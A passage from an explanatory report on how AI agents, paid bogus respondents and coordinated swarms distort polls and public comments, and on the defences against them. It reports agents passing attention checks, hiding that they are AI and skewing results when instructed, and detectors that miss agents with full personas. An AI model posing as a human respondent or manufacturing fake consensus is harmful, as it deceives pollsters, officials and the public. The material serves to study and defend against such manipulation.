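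The program made 10 mistakes across 6,000 attention checks, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president. Some researchers set tasks that are easy for a machine and hard for a person, such as quoting the Constitution exactly, and the program declined 97.7% of these. When the instructions were for humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

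Adding a one-sentence instruction to favor the Republican Party raised support for the Republican candidate in 2028 from 38% to 97%, while the imaginary people's stated party affiliations hardly changed. A pollster who checked the party balance of the sample would have found nothing wrong. Each survey cost about five cents to complete, and a typical one pays respondents $1.50.

Westwood then calculated how many biased answers would have changed the leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents each. It would have taken between 10 and 52 to change the leader, and between 55 and 97 to put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

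These numbers are small because the race was close. They also hold only if the fake respondents get into the poll, which the experiments didn't test. To save time, Westwood mostly generated answers without running the part of the program that imitates a person at a keyboard, and none of the fakes had to join a commercial panel and wait for an invitation. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, make this their main objection. Panels such as Prolific track each account's history and devices, so a fake would have to build up a believable record and avoid resembling the other fakes.

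The objection is sound, though one of its five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. *PNAS*, the journal that published the original paper, rejected the reply. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld the code. This is only partly fair, because the code that generates the answers is public. The missing code submits those answers to a survey website.

### From 70% to 63%

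Suppose 70% of adults are worried about AI risk, and 10% of a poll's respondents are machines that all answer "not worried". Real people make up the other 90%, so the poll shows 0.9 × 70%, or 63%. If *p* is the true share and *f* is the share of machines, the poll shows *p*(1 − *f*). To bring the result down to 50%, *f* has to be 1 − 0.5/0.7, or about 29%. Forty fake comments had the same effect in the first section because they made up 29% of the thread.

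If 10% of a poll's respondents were machines that all answered "worried", they would raise the result only from 70% to 73% if 70% of people were truly worried, but from 30% to 37% if 30% were.

A larger sample does not reduce the error that machine respondents cause. The margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 respondents and 1 point with 10,000, but the machines lower the result by 7 points in both polls, and the larger one looks more trustworthy. In a poll of 1,000, if about 4% of respondents are machines, they shift the result by as much as the margin of error.

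A 63% result is still a clear majority, so the headline might do little harm on its own. A trend is easier to fake. If one poll shows 70% and the next shows 63%, reporters will probably write that worry about AI is falling. Results on closely divided questions are even easier to change. In a poll of 1,600 people, it takes 640 added fake respondents to bring 70% down to half, but only about 50 to reverse a split of 42% to 39%, which the Foundation for American Innovation found on whether AI will be more helpful or more harmful.

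### How many machines there are now

Two attempts to count AI respondents in commercial panels gave very different answers. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. They detected agents in 11 to 16% of responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and in 1% or fewer on every other platform. Most of the detected responses were poor enough to suggest scripted bots rather than chatbots. When the team ran real chatbots through the survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure.

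Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the work and built the detector. In testing, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood turned down an invitation to collaborate and objects that outsiders can't examine the tool. The test used ordinary products such as ChatGPT and Claude, plus one agent that Prolific had made, so it doesn't show that the detector would catch a program designed to evade it. The 1% therefore includes only agents that were easy enough to find.

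*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. Of the people who took the tests in person, 2.4% failed, and correcting for such false alarms lowers the range to about 4% to 40%. Careless people at home may fail more often than people in a supervised room, so the top figure may include many humans. But the Prolific team used participants with high approval ratings, which probably lowered its count.

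The table applies the measured rates to the example above. It assumes the worst case, in which every suspected machine really is a machine and they all give the same answer.

| Measured share of machines | If all say "not worried" | If all say "worried" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (upper limit outside Mechanical Turk, Gordon's team) | 69% | 70% |
| 6% (best platform in the rival study) | 66% | 72% |
| 16% (Mechanical Turk, Gordon's team) | 59% | 75% |
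| 41% (worst platform in the rival study) | 41% | 82% |

Neither study reports machines set up to change a result. Most were probably run to collect the payment, and their answers would be spread unevenly across the options. Without any political instruction, the answers from Westwood's program favored the Democratic candidate by 56% to 38%, although its imaginary people were only slightly more likely to be Democrats than Republicans.

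The companies that run survey panels have mostly replied that theirs contain few or no AI agents. CloudResearch at first said it had found none. In *The Bots Have Arrived*, Robinson later put them at under 0.1% of the company's traffic and described most as crude but a handful as "genuinely impressive". Verasight (2026) cites the Prolific study as proof that its respondents are human and says it verifies members when they join and limits how many surveys they take. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, Bradley (2026), Prolific's chief executive, promises researchers double their money back for any response that turns out to come from an AI agent. These companies have the best data on the problem, but they also have the most to lose from a high figure.

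Some warnings have also been premature. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* comes from a team that had earlier suggested bots were already in its Prolific data. The team now accepts that the signs it relied on were insufficient.

Machine respondents will get harder to count. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors easily spot people who paste in a chatbot's text but do little better than chance against an agent that takes on a full persona. Agents' behavior over a whole survey still revealed them more often. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that AI agents often identified themselves and declined surveys meant for humans, but Westwood's results show that a short set of instructions can stop them from doing so. Researchers will therefore detect ordinary users' agents much more easily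 than agents set up to fake responses.

### People who answer for money

Human cheats are still a bigger problem than machines in most panels. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center test of 11,114 opt-in respondents in November 2024. The test included four claims that almost nobody could truthfully make, and 18% of respondents made at least one of them. For example, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, an invented social network.

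People who answer this way tend to say yes to everything. Before any screening, 7% of the sample answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, and removing everyone who fell for a trap cut this to 1%. Such people would make worry look more common in a poll that asks "Are you worried about AI?" and less common in one that asks "Do you trust AI companies?" The traps would not have caught Westwood's program, which denied every impossible claim.

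Checking identities didn't help in this test. Pew asked respondents for their names and addresses and kept only those it could match to voter records, but the share who habitually answered yes rose to 12%. Honest respondents were more likely to withhold their details, and some cheats gave details that matched, possibly somebody else's.

Screening out bogus respondents can expose other errors in a sample. Before screening, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris each had 48%, close to the true result. After screening, Harris led by 3 to 7 points, depending on the method. The genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, and the bogus ones, who tend to say they voted for the winner, had offset this bias.

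A British case shows how far such respondents can mislead the public even when nobody is trying to. In 2025 the Bible Society published a YouGov survey in which monthly churchgoing among 18- to 24-year-olds rose from 4% in 2018 to 16% in 2024. According to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026), the survey led to a year of headlines and debate about a Christian revival. YouGov then admitted that it had failed to switch on some of its fraud checks, and the society withdrew the report. The British Social Attitudes survey, which picks homes at random, had shown no such rise. Its figures, cited by Pew Research Center, put churchgoing Christians at 8% of 18- to 34-year-olds in 2018 and 6% in 2024.

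### Random samples and what they cost

A pollster who draws a random sample chooses the respondents, so nobody can volunteer. Pew mails letters to randomly selected home addresses and invites the people who respond to join its panel. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy compares what a cheat could earn from opt-in surveys and from Pew's panel. Five fake accounts that each completed 200 opt-in surveys a day at $1 apiece would bring in $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel takes fewer than two surveys a month, at about $11 each, and can earn about $22. Random selection would also make it hard for someone to change the results, since one person can't get hundreds of places on the panel.

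Telephone polls have the same protection if a computer picks the numbers at random, but few people answer them. By 2018, the response rate for Pew's telephone polls was about 6%, and the people who respond may differ from those who don't.

Opt-in respondents cost more than they appear to when many of them are unusable. Bradley puts the cost of a good respondent at $8.26 on panels that recruit their own members, as Prolific does, and $74.43 on marketplaces. The comparison relies on Prolific's own quality standard, and the result favors Prolific's kind of panel.

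Pew doesn't publish a price for its polls, but paying 1,000 respondents $11 each would cost $11,000, not counting letters, staff and panel recruitment. Telephone polls with human interviewers typically cost tens of thousands of dollars, because interviewers call many people for each one who answers. For a campaign group or local newspaper that wants a quick figure on AI, a good opt-in panel will usually be much cheaper.

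Opt-in polls are often good enough for a broad question put to all adults. They do badly on young people and on rare beliefs, because a few bogus answers make up a large share of a small total. Kennedy also notes that some random-sample polls have been far off in recent elections because the pollsters weighted them badly. YouGov's polls on AI and extinction are opt-in, so their results for young adults deserve particular caution. The finding that many Americans worry about AI is more reliable, because Pew also found it using a randomly recruited panel.

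### Polls without people

Some polls have no human respondents. In *silicon sampling*, a researcher asks a language model to answer a questionnaire as if it were a particular imaginary person, such as a woman in her thirties with a college degree. Repeating this thousands of times produces something that looks like a poll.

How well language models predict people's survey answers depends heavily on the question. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave three models some of each Taiwanese respondent's survey answers and had them predict the rest. The models were right 52% of the time, within 6 points of a statistical model trained on data from the same population. Their accuracy was 67% on attitudes to political parties but only 23% on Taiwan's sovereignty, one of the main issues in its politics.

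A model can match a survey's totals without producing realistic respondents. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compared whole sets of answers from two American surveys with sets produced by six AI models, measuring how far each real person was from the nearest simulated one. In the main test, every model did worse than a crude method that drew each answer separately from the real totals, ignoring how one person's answers fit together. Some models produced too many typical people, and others produced combinations of answers that nobody gave. Stronger models and longer prompts sometimes beat the crude method, but none beat a fairly simple statistical model of how pairs of answers go together.

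According to Kennedy, Pew's own experiments and other studies found that simulated samples stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats and understate disagreement. Opinion on AI is also hard to simulate because it changes. A model trained mostly on older text might well miss the recent rise in worry among liberals.

News reports have presented simulated answers as public opinion. In March 2026, Heartland Forward's *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reported that 52.6% of Americans trust physicians. The document explained that the New York company Aaru had simulated the respondents, and it called the method "exceptionally accurate". Axios then reported that most people trust their doctors and nurses. According to New Statesman (2026), Axios didn't at first label the figure as simulated. Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would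 Say* quotes the later editor's note, which called Aaru "an AI simulation research firm". The poll aggregator 50+1 (2026) found a second simulated poll in the same week and explained why it doesn't collect simulated polls.

A clearly labeled simulated poll is a forecast of what people would say, and readers can judge it as one. If the label is missing, readers will think thousands of people answered, which makes the poll a fabricated consensus signal even if the percentage happens to be right.

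People can also fake polls without an AI model. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) reports that a firm called Median Strategies released two election polls in the summer of 2026 and later admitted faking them. One showed Francesca Hong leading David Crowley by 23 points in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which Crowley then won by half a point. The other showed Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, nearly 12 points ahead, and Bass cited it as a sign of momentum. Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate, was behind the firm, which called the episode a social experiment. No vote will ever test a made-up figure for how many Americans fear AI the way an election soon tests a fake election poll.

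### Asking what others think

Even an accurate poll of people's own beliefs doesn't show what they think others believe. A pollster can measure both with two questions, such as "How worried are you that AI could cause a catastrophe?" and "Out of 100 American adults, how many would say they are at least somewhat worried?" The climate studies showed why both should go to the same people in matching words, alongside some questions about minority views. Half the sample should get the second question first, because people who have just stated their own view may lean on it when they guess what others think. A pollster could also ask whether respondents would be willing to tell colleagues or neighbours what they think.

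Machines can also distort the comparison between what people think and what they believe others think. Suppose 70% of people are worried about AI risk, but their average guess is that 60% are, a gap of 10 points. If 10% of respondents are machines that answer "not worried" and guess that 30% of people are worried, the poll will show 63% worried and an average guess of 57%. Because the measured gap is only 6 points, a researcher would conclude that people understand each other better than they do.

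Paying respondents for accuracy helps with their guesses about what others believe. They otherwise have little reason to think hard, and some will give a figure that flatters their own side. In a 2015 paper on political facts, John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues found that small payments for correct answers, and for admitting ignorance, sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans, so some of the apparent disagreement had come from party loyalty. Pollsters can pay for good guesses about others because the poll itself supplies the right answer, but nobody can yet check an answer about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Payment also gives people a reason to look the figure up, so pollsters should ask about results that aren't public yet. It won't remove the pull towards 50%, which comes from honest uncertainty.

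The psychologist Dražen Prelec found a way to reward honesty about the respondent's own view, even where nobody can check it. In a method he published in 2004, each answer scores according to how much more common it turns out to be than people predicted. The score is roughly

log(actual share who gave the answer / average predicted share).

If 70% of respondents say they are worried and the average guess was 60%, "worried" gets a positive score, log(0.7/0.6), and "not worried" gets a negative one, log(0.3/0.4). Honest answers have the higher expected score because people tend to treat their own view as a sign of what others think. A worried person might guess that 65% are worried and expect calmer people to guess lower. She should therefore expect "worried" to be more common than the average prediction, and a calm person should expect the same of "not worried". This holds only if most other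 people answer honestly and the sample is large.

Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy later used the same comparison to find correct answers, and called it the "surprisingly popular" method. Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 60 people out of 100 wrongly say yes and expect 90% to agree with them. The other 40 know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know the mistake is common, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction for yes is 82%, but only 60% said it. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted, so the method picks it over the majority's answer. In tests on several kinds of question, the method made about 21% fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

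This method is not a reliable way to settle who is right about AI risk. It works when the better informed also know what mistake everyone else will make, and it isn't clear who that is in this debate. Uncertainty also pulls people's guesses about others' opinions towards 50%. If 70% are worried and this pull alone lowers the average guess to 57%, "worried" comes out as surprisingly popular, but so would almost any majority view.

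The method is also easier to corrupt than a headcount. Suppose again that 70% of people are worried and that people guess on average that 60% are. A forger adds machines that answer "not worried" but guess that 100% of people are worried. If machines make up 10% of respondents, the poll shows 63% worried and the average guess rises to 64%, which makes "not worried" the surprisingly popular answer. Machines would have to make up about 29% of respondents to remove the worried majority in a headcount.

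## Identity checks, disclosure rules and detection

Pollsters can guard against fabricated responses by choosing whom to ask. Comment sections, air districts and legislatures have to accept comments from anyone, so they need other ways to tell whether forty comments came from forty people. Researchers and legislators have proposed several, and a few are already in use.

### Making forgery more expensive

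The broadest set of proposals is in a January 2026 *Science* article on AI swarms by Schroeder and colleagues. Its 22 co-authors include Sander van der Linden, who ran the experiment on the Oregon Petition.

They argue that earlier campaigns were limited because people had to run them. Staff cost money, post on rigid schedules and are slow to learn which messages work. A swarm could try many versions of a message, keep the ones that spread and carry on for years with little supervision. The harm they stress is that people's judgments stop being independent of one another, which also drives the cascade models. They also expect forgers to write for AI systems. A pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. Acutus, the fake newsroom, invited the same kind of collection.

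Schroeder and colleagues recommend detecting unlikely coordination, letting people prove they are human without giving a name, setting up an "AI Influence Observatory" and reducing the money to be made from fake engagement. They claim that defenders can make forgery more expensive and more likely to be discovered, but not that anyone can prevent it. The article doesn't test these defences, and they describe the harms as conditional.

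They are less sure about some of their other ideas. Optional "AI shields" would label posts that probably came from a swarm, but a swarm could file false reports to get its opponents labelled. They also suggest that official AI agents could post clearly marked rebuttals, but call this perhaps the most dangerous measure of all, because a government could use such agents against its critics.

### One person, one account

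A *personhood credential* is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, without revealing anything else about them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to trace what the holder does with it, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

A state could give everybody with a tax number a digital credential showing that they are a real person. The issuer checks each person offline, by meeting them or examining a physical document, and the credential is then stored on their phone. When the holder signs up to a forum, the phone sends a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one, along with a pseudonym that works only on that forum. If the holder tries to open a second account there, the phone sends the same pseudonym and the forum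 can refuse. The phone sends a different pseudonym to another website, so the two sites can't match their records.

If the commission had required a credential for each comment and accepted only one comment per credential, it would have stopped the 19-year-old who filed 7.7 million comments on net neutrality. It would also have stopped the marketing firms, because they had consumers' names and addresses but not their phones. Adler and colleagues suggest that governments start with public comments.

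However, the limit is one credential per person *per issuer*. The proposal is to have several competing issuers, so that no single institution controls who counts as a person. If a forum accepts credentials from five issuers, one person can open five accounts by signing up with all of them, and eight people could produce the forty fake commenters. A forum can avoid this by accepting only one issuer, but that gives the issuer a great deal of power.

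The best-known existing system is World, which Sam Altman co-founded. Its users prove they are human by having a device called an Orb scan their eyes. It had 6 million sign-ups by July 2024, according to Adler and colleagues. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) reports plans to expand it on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign, which are not places where people debate AI policy.

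### What a credential can't prove

Around 850 million people have no official identity document. If a site requires a credential based on one, they can't comment at all, and if the credential is optional, readers may ignore comments from people without it. World doesn't require documents, but it does require travel. By October 2026 its app was available in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reports that proof of being human still required a visit to an Orb.

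The second drawback is that identity checks may discourage anonymous speech, which the United States Supreme Court has called "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". An AI company's employee who wants to warn the public may need anonymity. A well-designed personhood credential keeps the employee's name secret, but the employee has to believe that it does. Open Rights Group's *Roblox, Reddit and Discord users compelled to use biometric ID system* objects to the face scans that large platforms use to check ages. Those scans are less private than personhood credentials, but somebody looking into a phone's camera can't easily tell the two apart. People who misunderstand the system may stop speaking publicly, so a measure against fake accounts could also silence some real people.

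People could rent out their credentials. If they charged $10 each, the 20,000 emails about gas heaters would have cost $200,000, compared with $10,000 at the price the broadband industry paid per comment in 2017. The higher figure is close to the $150,000 that Chevron gave to one opposition group in the San Francisco Bay Area. A prankster or a small campaign couldn't afford that, but a company with a lot at stake might pay it. Credential holders could also hand their accounts to an AI agent after signing up. The credential would still limit each person to one account, but it wouldn't show who wrote the posts.

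Real people who are paid to post pass every identity check. Build American AI's influencers and the people who shared Urban Legend's links each had their own account, and a badge marking them as verified humans might have made their scripted posts more convincing. Adler and colleagues also recognise the opposite problem, that readers may dismiss people without a credential as fake. They compare this to the liar's dividend.

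The paper's three lead authors worked at OpenAI, Microsoft and Harvard, and another co-author worked at the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen Horowitz. Some of the companies that make convincing fakes cheap to produce would also gain from selling proof that a user is human. This conflict of interest doesn't affect how the cryptography works, but it is a reason to want public issuers too.

### Looking for coordination

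A detector can examine how a group of accounts behaves together, without judging whether any single message reads as machine-written. Suppose two unrelated accounts each post ten times a day at random moments. A day has 720 two-minute windows, so the accounts would post in the same window about 10 × 10/720, or 0.14, times a day, which is roughly four times a month. Sixty times a month would be hard to explain by chance.

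On a large platform, though, rare coincidences happen often. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a coincidence with a one-in-a-million chance for any pair would turn up about 500,000 times. Real people also don't post at random, because they wake at similar hours and react to the same news, as they did when Jacob Coxon resigned.

Such detectors are hard to test because nobody knows for certain which accounts on a real platform are fake. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, got around this by collecting a million messages from 195 public channels on the messaging service Telegram and adding fake channels to their copy of the data. About a fifth of the collected messages were about the Israel–Gaza and Israel–Iran conflicts. An AI model wrote the fake channels' posts, which promoted invented stories. The researchers published nothing on Telegram.

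Detectors that looked for a single giveaway, such as identical text, worked only on campaigns that had it. A detector that compared the meaning of posts across channels found every loud campaign, including those that mixed English and Russian, and wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary channels. It did badly on quiet campaigns. To catch 80% of the fake channels in the hardest one, it also had to flag 16.6% of the ordinary channels. With ten fake channels among roughly 195 ordinary ones, that means 8 correct flags and about 32 wrong ones.

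The errors were also unevenly spread across groups of channels. In that campaign the detector wrongly flagged 30% of the channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis class as alternative geopolitics, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the Israeli ones. A cruder detector, which matched words instead of meanings, flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels during the June 2025 war and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. Some groups were very small (there were only eight Israeli channels), so the exact percentages mean little. Channels that relay the same sources were most at risk of being wrongly flagged, and many sincere activists do this too.

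A detector that wrongly removes more real comments from one side than the other could distort the apparent balance of opinion, even if nobody posts fake comments. Suppose 70 of 100 real commenters are worried about AI. If a detector wrongly removes 30% of the worried ones, because they all link to the same few articles, and none of the others, 49 of the remaining 79 are worried. The visible share falls from 70% to 62%. It would rise if the detector instead removed industry supporters for repeating each other.

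*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that not all coordination is manipulation. Real opponents who signed in against Washington State's income tax at the Republicans' request would look coordinated, as would an environmental group that forwarded its members' comments in New Mexico. Coordination is a good reason to investigate, but someone still has to ask the senders to find out whether it was manipulation.

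Schroeder and colleagues recommend testing detectors in simulated networks of AI agents. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tried this, and every detector failed. Their simulated channels resembled each other about 40 times more than the real ones did, so even ordinary activity looked like a coordinated campaign. Such simulations can mislead their builders, but they may also show what happens if more people write their posts with the same few AI models.

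### Why most flagged accounts could be real

Even an accurate detector flags mostly real accounts when fakes are rare. If 2% of a platform's 10,000 accounts are fake, a detector that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the real accounts will flag 190 fake accounts and 490 real ones.

| | Fake | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 190 | 490 | 680 |

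Only 190 of the 680 flagged accounts are fake, or 28%. In general, if *p* is the share of accounts that are fake, *c* the share of fakes that the detector catches and *e* the share of real accounts it wrongly flags, the share of flagged accounts that are fake is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*e*).

Catching all 200 fakes would raise the share of flagged accounts that are fake to only 29%. Reducing the wrong flags from 5% to 0.5% of real accounts would raise it to about 80%. A second test also helps a lot, as long as its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If investigators put the 680 flagged accounts through another equally accurate test, about 180 fakes and 25 real accounts would fail it, so 88% of the accounts that failed both tests would be fake.

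One test may be enough where fakes are common. In the thread with 40 fakes among 140 commenters, the same detector would flag 38 fakes and 5 real people. A platform that scans everyone should therefore treat a flag as a reason to look closer, while a moderator who already has reason to suspect a particular thread can rely on a flag more.

Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, with a process for correcting errors. In the example above, the company would publicly cast suspicion on 490 real people to expose 190 fake accounts. Anyone who wanted to dismiss those people's views could then point to an official list. Publishing only after a second check would avoid most of this harm, but would let the fake accounts post for longer.

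### What happened when X showed where accounts are run

Platforms can also publish what they know about an account and leave readers to judge. In November 2025, X began showing on each profile the country or region where it believes the account is based. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *A new X update is pulling back the curtain on MAGA influencers*, reported that an Ivanka Trump fan account with more than 1 million followers turned out to be based in Nigeria. X also made mistakes, such as placing the American author Hank Green in Japan, and it withdrew some of the data within hours.

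Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, measured the effect of location transparency on 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. X's data contradicted the claim for half of them. The researchers compared how posting changed in the two groups from seven weeks before the launch to fourteen weeks after it, so anything affecting all accounts equally, such as a busy news week, would cancel out.

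Accounts with a mismatch posted 13.1% less than they otherwise would have. The drop was 29% for accounts in Africa and 24% for those in Asia, while posting by accounts in Europe hardly changed. This fits the idea that the display mostly restrained people who were pretending, since an American who has moved to London, for example, has nothing to hide. X also suspended 3% of the mismatched accounts, against 0.3% of the others, on unknown dates. Chuai and colleagues think the suspensions made little difference to the result.

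Reposts and replies per post stayed about the same, probably because the location appears on the profile page, which people rarely open before replying. The display therefore works by making some impostors post less. If the forty fake commenters each posted 13% less, the worried share of the thread would rise from 50% to 52%, still far below the true 70%. A label beside every post might have a larger effect, but nobody has tested that on X, and it could also do more harm. Chuai and colleagues cite research that found showing locations on the Chinese platform Weibo led to more abuse of people from particular regions.

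The display was already running when accounts linked to China posted about data centers in January 2026. X suspended them within days and they had no audience, so it's unclear whether the display played any part. It would not have helped against the American campaigns, because their operators were where they said they were. A mismatch between claimed and displayed location doesn't prove deceit, since travel, emigration and the VPNs that many people use for privacy can cause one.

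### Money and shared evidence

The mismatched accounts in that study leaned neither left nor right on average, but they posted more scams and cryptocurrency promotion than other accounts. Chuai and colleagues conclude that the mismatched accounts look at least as much like cross-border fraud as foreign political influence. This supports the proposal by Schroeder and colleagues to make swarms less profitable. They want platforms to pay nothing for posts spread by a swarm, discount fake engagement when ranking posts, and publish audited figures for bot traffic. Platforms have little reason to do this unprompted, because fake accounts inflate the numbers they show to advertisers.

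The Bangladesh-based page "Indiana Life" would probably have no reason to operate if Facebook stopped paying for such traffic, but a campaign that spends money to change opinion, as the broadband industry's did, wouldn't be affected. Since 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has also banned the sale of fake followers and views, but only when the buyer wants them for a commercial purpose.

The AI Influence Observatory would be a network of universities, nonprofits and international bodies that collects evidence in a standard form and publishes verified reports. It would have been useful in the data center case, where a body with access to the accounts could have published one report on the operation, including how few people had seen the posts.

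The observatory's weakness is that people may not trust it. Stanford University cut back its Internet Observatory in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional inquiries, and the critics who describe AI safety groups as a self-reinforcing "blob" would say the same of any observatory with similar donors. To earn trust, it would need funding from several sides and a record of exposing campaigns that its own supporters liked. Schroeder and colleagues propose that it publish evidence and leave penalties to regulators, which should make it less threatening.

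### Laws against fake participation

California now has a law aimed at the kind of campaign that targeted the Southern California air district. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1159 on September 30, 2026, after both chambers passed it with no votes against, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). It should take effect on January 1, 2027, as most California laws signed in 2026 do. The law prohibits knowingly using AI to make it appear that a real person contacted a government agency. It also establishes that AI systems are not "persons" with a right to comment or request records.

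People can still use AI to help with their own comments, as long as they don't send more than an ordinary person would. This is close to the distinction between help and fabrication in the section on public comments, except that the law doesn't cover a sponsor who writes the letter.

The new provision's main weakness is that it covers the use of AI but not forgery itself. A marketing firm that copied names from a database and attached a form letter by hand would not break it, and using the 2017 program that swapped synonyms in a template probably wouldn't either. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in Southern California. If that is true, the provision wouldn't have applied even if all 20,000 emails had been forged. Other laws might have applied, as New York's did when the attorney general pursued the marketing firms behind the net neutrality comments.

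Proving that a comment came from AI is also a problem. The law lets agencies use detection tools that AI companies must provide under an earlier California act. But *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes those tools as checking audio, images and video, and public comments are mostly text. The committee also acknowledged that, since no agency treats AI as a person today, "it is not entirely clear what effect this bill will have". The committee then added the ban on false representation, which gave the bill most of its force, but the final text names no penalty.

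Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They feared that officials could dismiss unwelcome comments as AI-generated, or question people about how they wrote them. Californians may speak at local meetings without giving their real name, and it's hard to check whether someone is real without asking who they are. The coalition also worried that the limit on volume might discourage reporters from using AI to send the same records request to hundreds of agencies.

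Associations of cities and counties overstated the evidence in a letter to the legislative committee. They wrote that "many" supposed senders in Southern California had been unaware of the emails, but the air district had reached five people, and three were unaware.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to make clear that their chatbots are machines and to mark AI-generated images, sound and text so that software can recognise them, as far as this is technically feasible. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it. These duties apply from August 2, 2026, though systems already on the market get some extra months to comply with the marking rule. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

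The Act's duty to disclose AI-written text lapses if a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. If Acutus had had European readers, it might have claimed this exemption on the basis of its 44-second editorial reviews, and a regulator would have had to show that the reviews were a sham. The Act also doesn't require an operator to disclose that forty accounts belong to one person, though that fact matters most to someone trying to judge how many people hold an opinion.

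### The gap for influencers

American law has strict disclosure rules for paid product endorsements but lax ones for paid opinions on AI policy. The Federal Trade Commission's guidelines require people who are paid to promote a product to say so clearly. The commission regulates commerce, though, so the guidelines don't cover a paid video that urges Americans to beat China at AI without selling anything.

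The Federal Election Commission requires a notice on ads that campaigns pay websites to run, but not on posts that influencers are paid to write on their own accounts. Campaigns have to report their spending, but a report may name only the agency that hired the influencers. Since 2024, California has required influencers to disclose payments from committees that support or oppose a candidate or ballot measure. The Build American AI script mentioned no candidate or ballot measure. Most of the Urban Legend campaigns were about chip sales and AI companies, so they too would mostly have fallen outside these election rules.

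Much of the gap would close if anyone paid to post about public policy had to name, in the post, the organisation that ultimately paid. This rule would have covered the mothers on TikTok, the articles about Nvidia and the three cautious pieces on AI safety. It is harder to apply to grants. A researcher funded by a foundation for years isn't posting what the foundation dictates, and readers would soon ignore a notice on every post, but a line on the researcher's profile would be reasonable.

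Such a rule would rely on somebody catching those who ignore it. Dowdell found the Urban Legend posts only because the links contained traces of the payments. Foreign operators who already pose as Americans would ignore the rule. It would also deter some people who have honest reasons to keep a donor private. The courts might object too, because they protect political speech more strongly than advertising.

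### Giving officials something better than a count

All these measures try to remove fake voices, but officials could instead stop relying on the number of voices. An air district that wants to know what residents think of a fee on gas heaters can pay for a poll with a random sample. Even a $100,000 poll would have been a small expense for rules that the district expected to prevent about 2,500 deaths.

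Publishing poll results also helps readers, because someone who knows that 70% of people are worried has less need to judge public opinion from a comment thread. The German climate experiment suggests that such figures shift people's guesses about what others believe by a few points for at least two weeks, but barely change their own beliefs. The polls would have to use a panel that excludes automated respondents, and pollsters would have to repeat them, since figures on a subject like AI can go out of date within months.

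Officials can read public comments for what polls can't supply, such as facts and arguments they had overlooked. Many of the 20,000 emails in Southern California presumably made the same few points about cost. A clerk could have sorted them by argument and given the board a short list that mentioned the price of rewiring an old house once. One letter from an electrician with real figures could then count for more than thousands of copies of the same email. Rulemaking is already supposed to work this way.

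AI makes such reading practical. *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking* (Weinberg, 2026) describes Engaged California, a state programme in which AI helped summarise more than 1,000 detailed responses from residents after the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires. The programme kept people's own words, and in a second exercise, with public employees, officials could trace each recommendation back to specific comments. Fort Collins, Colorado, did something similar with over 4,000 long responses about land use. Weinberg works with Carnegie California, which helped develop these methods, and reports no comparison with ordinary staff reading the same comments.

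Reading for content also has weak points. An AI model that summarises 20,000 letters may still describe the most frequent complaint as the main concern, so the number of letters would again influence the result. Staff can prevent some of this by removing near-copies first and by reporting arguments without saying how many people made them. A swarm could also invent experiences, such as a child whose asthma improved or a family that can't afford a new heater. An agency should check any such story it relies on, which is feasible for ten stories but not for ten thousand.

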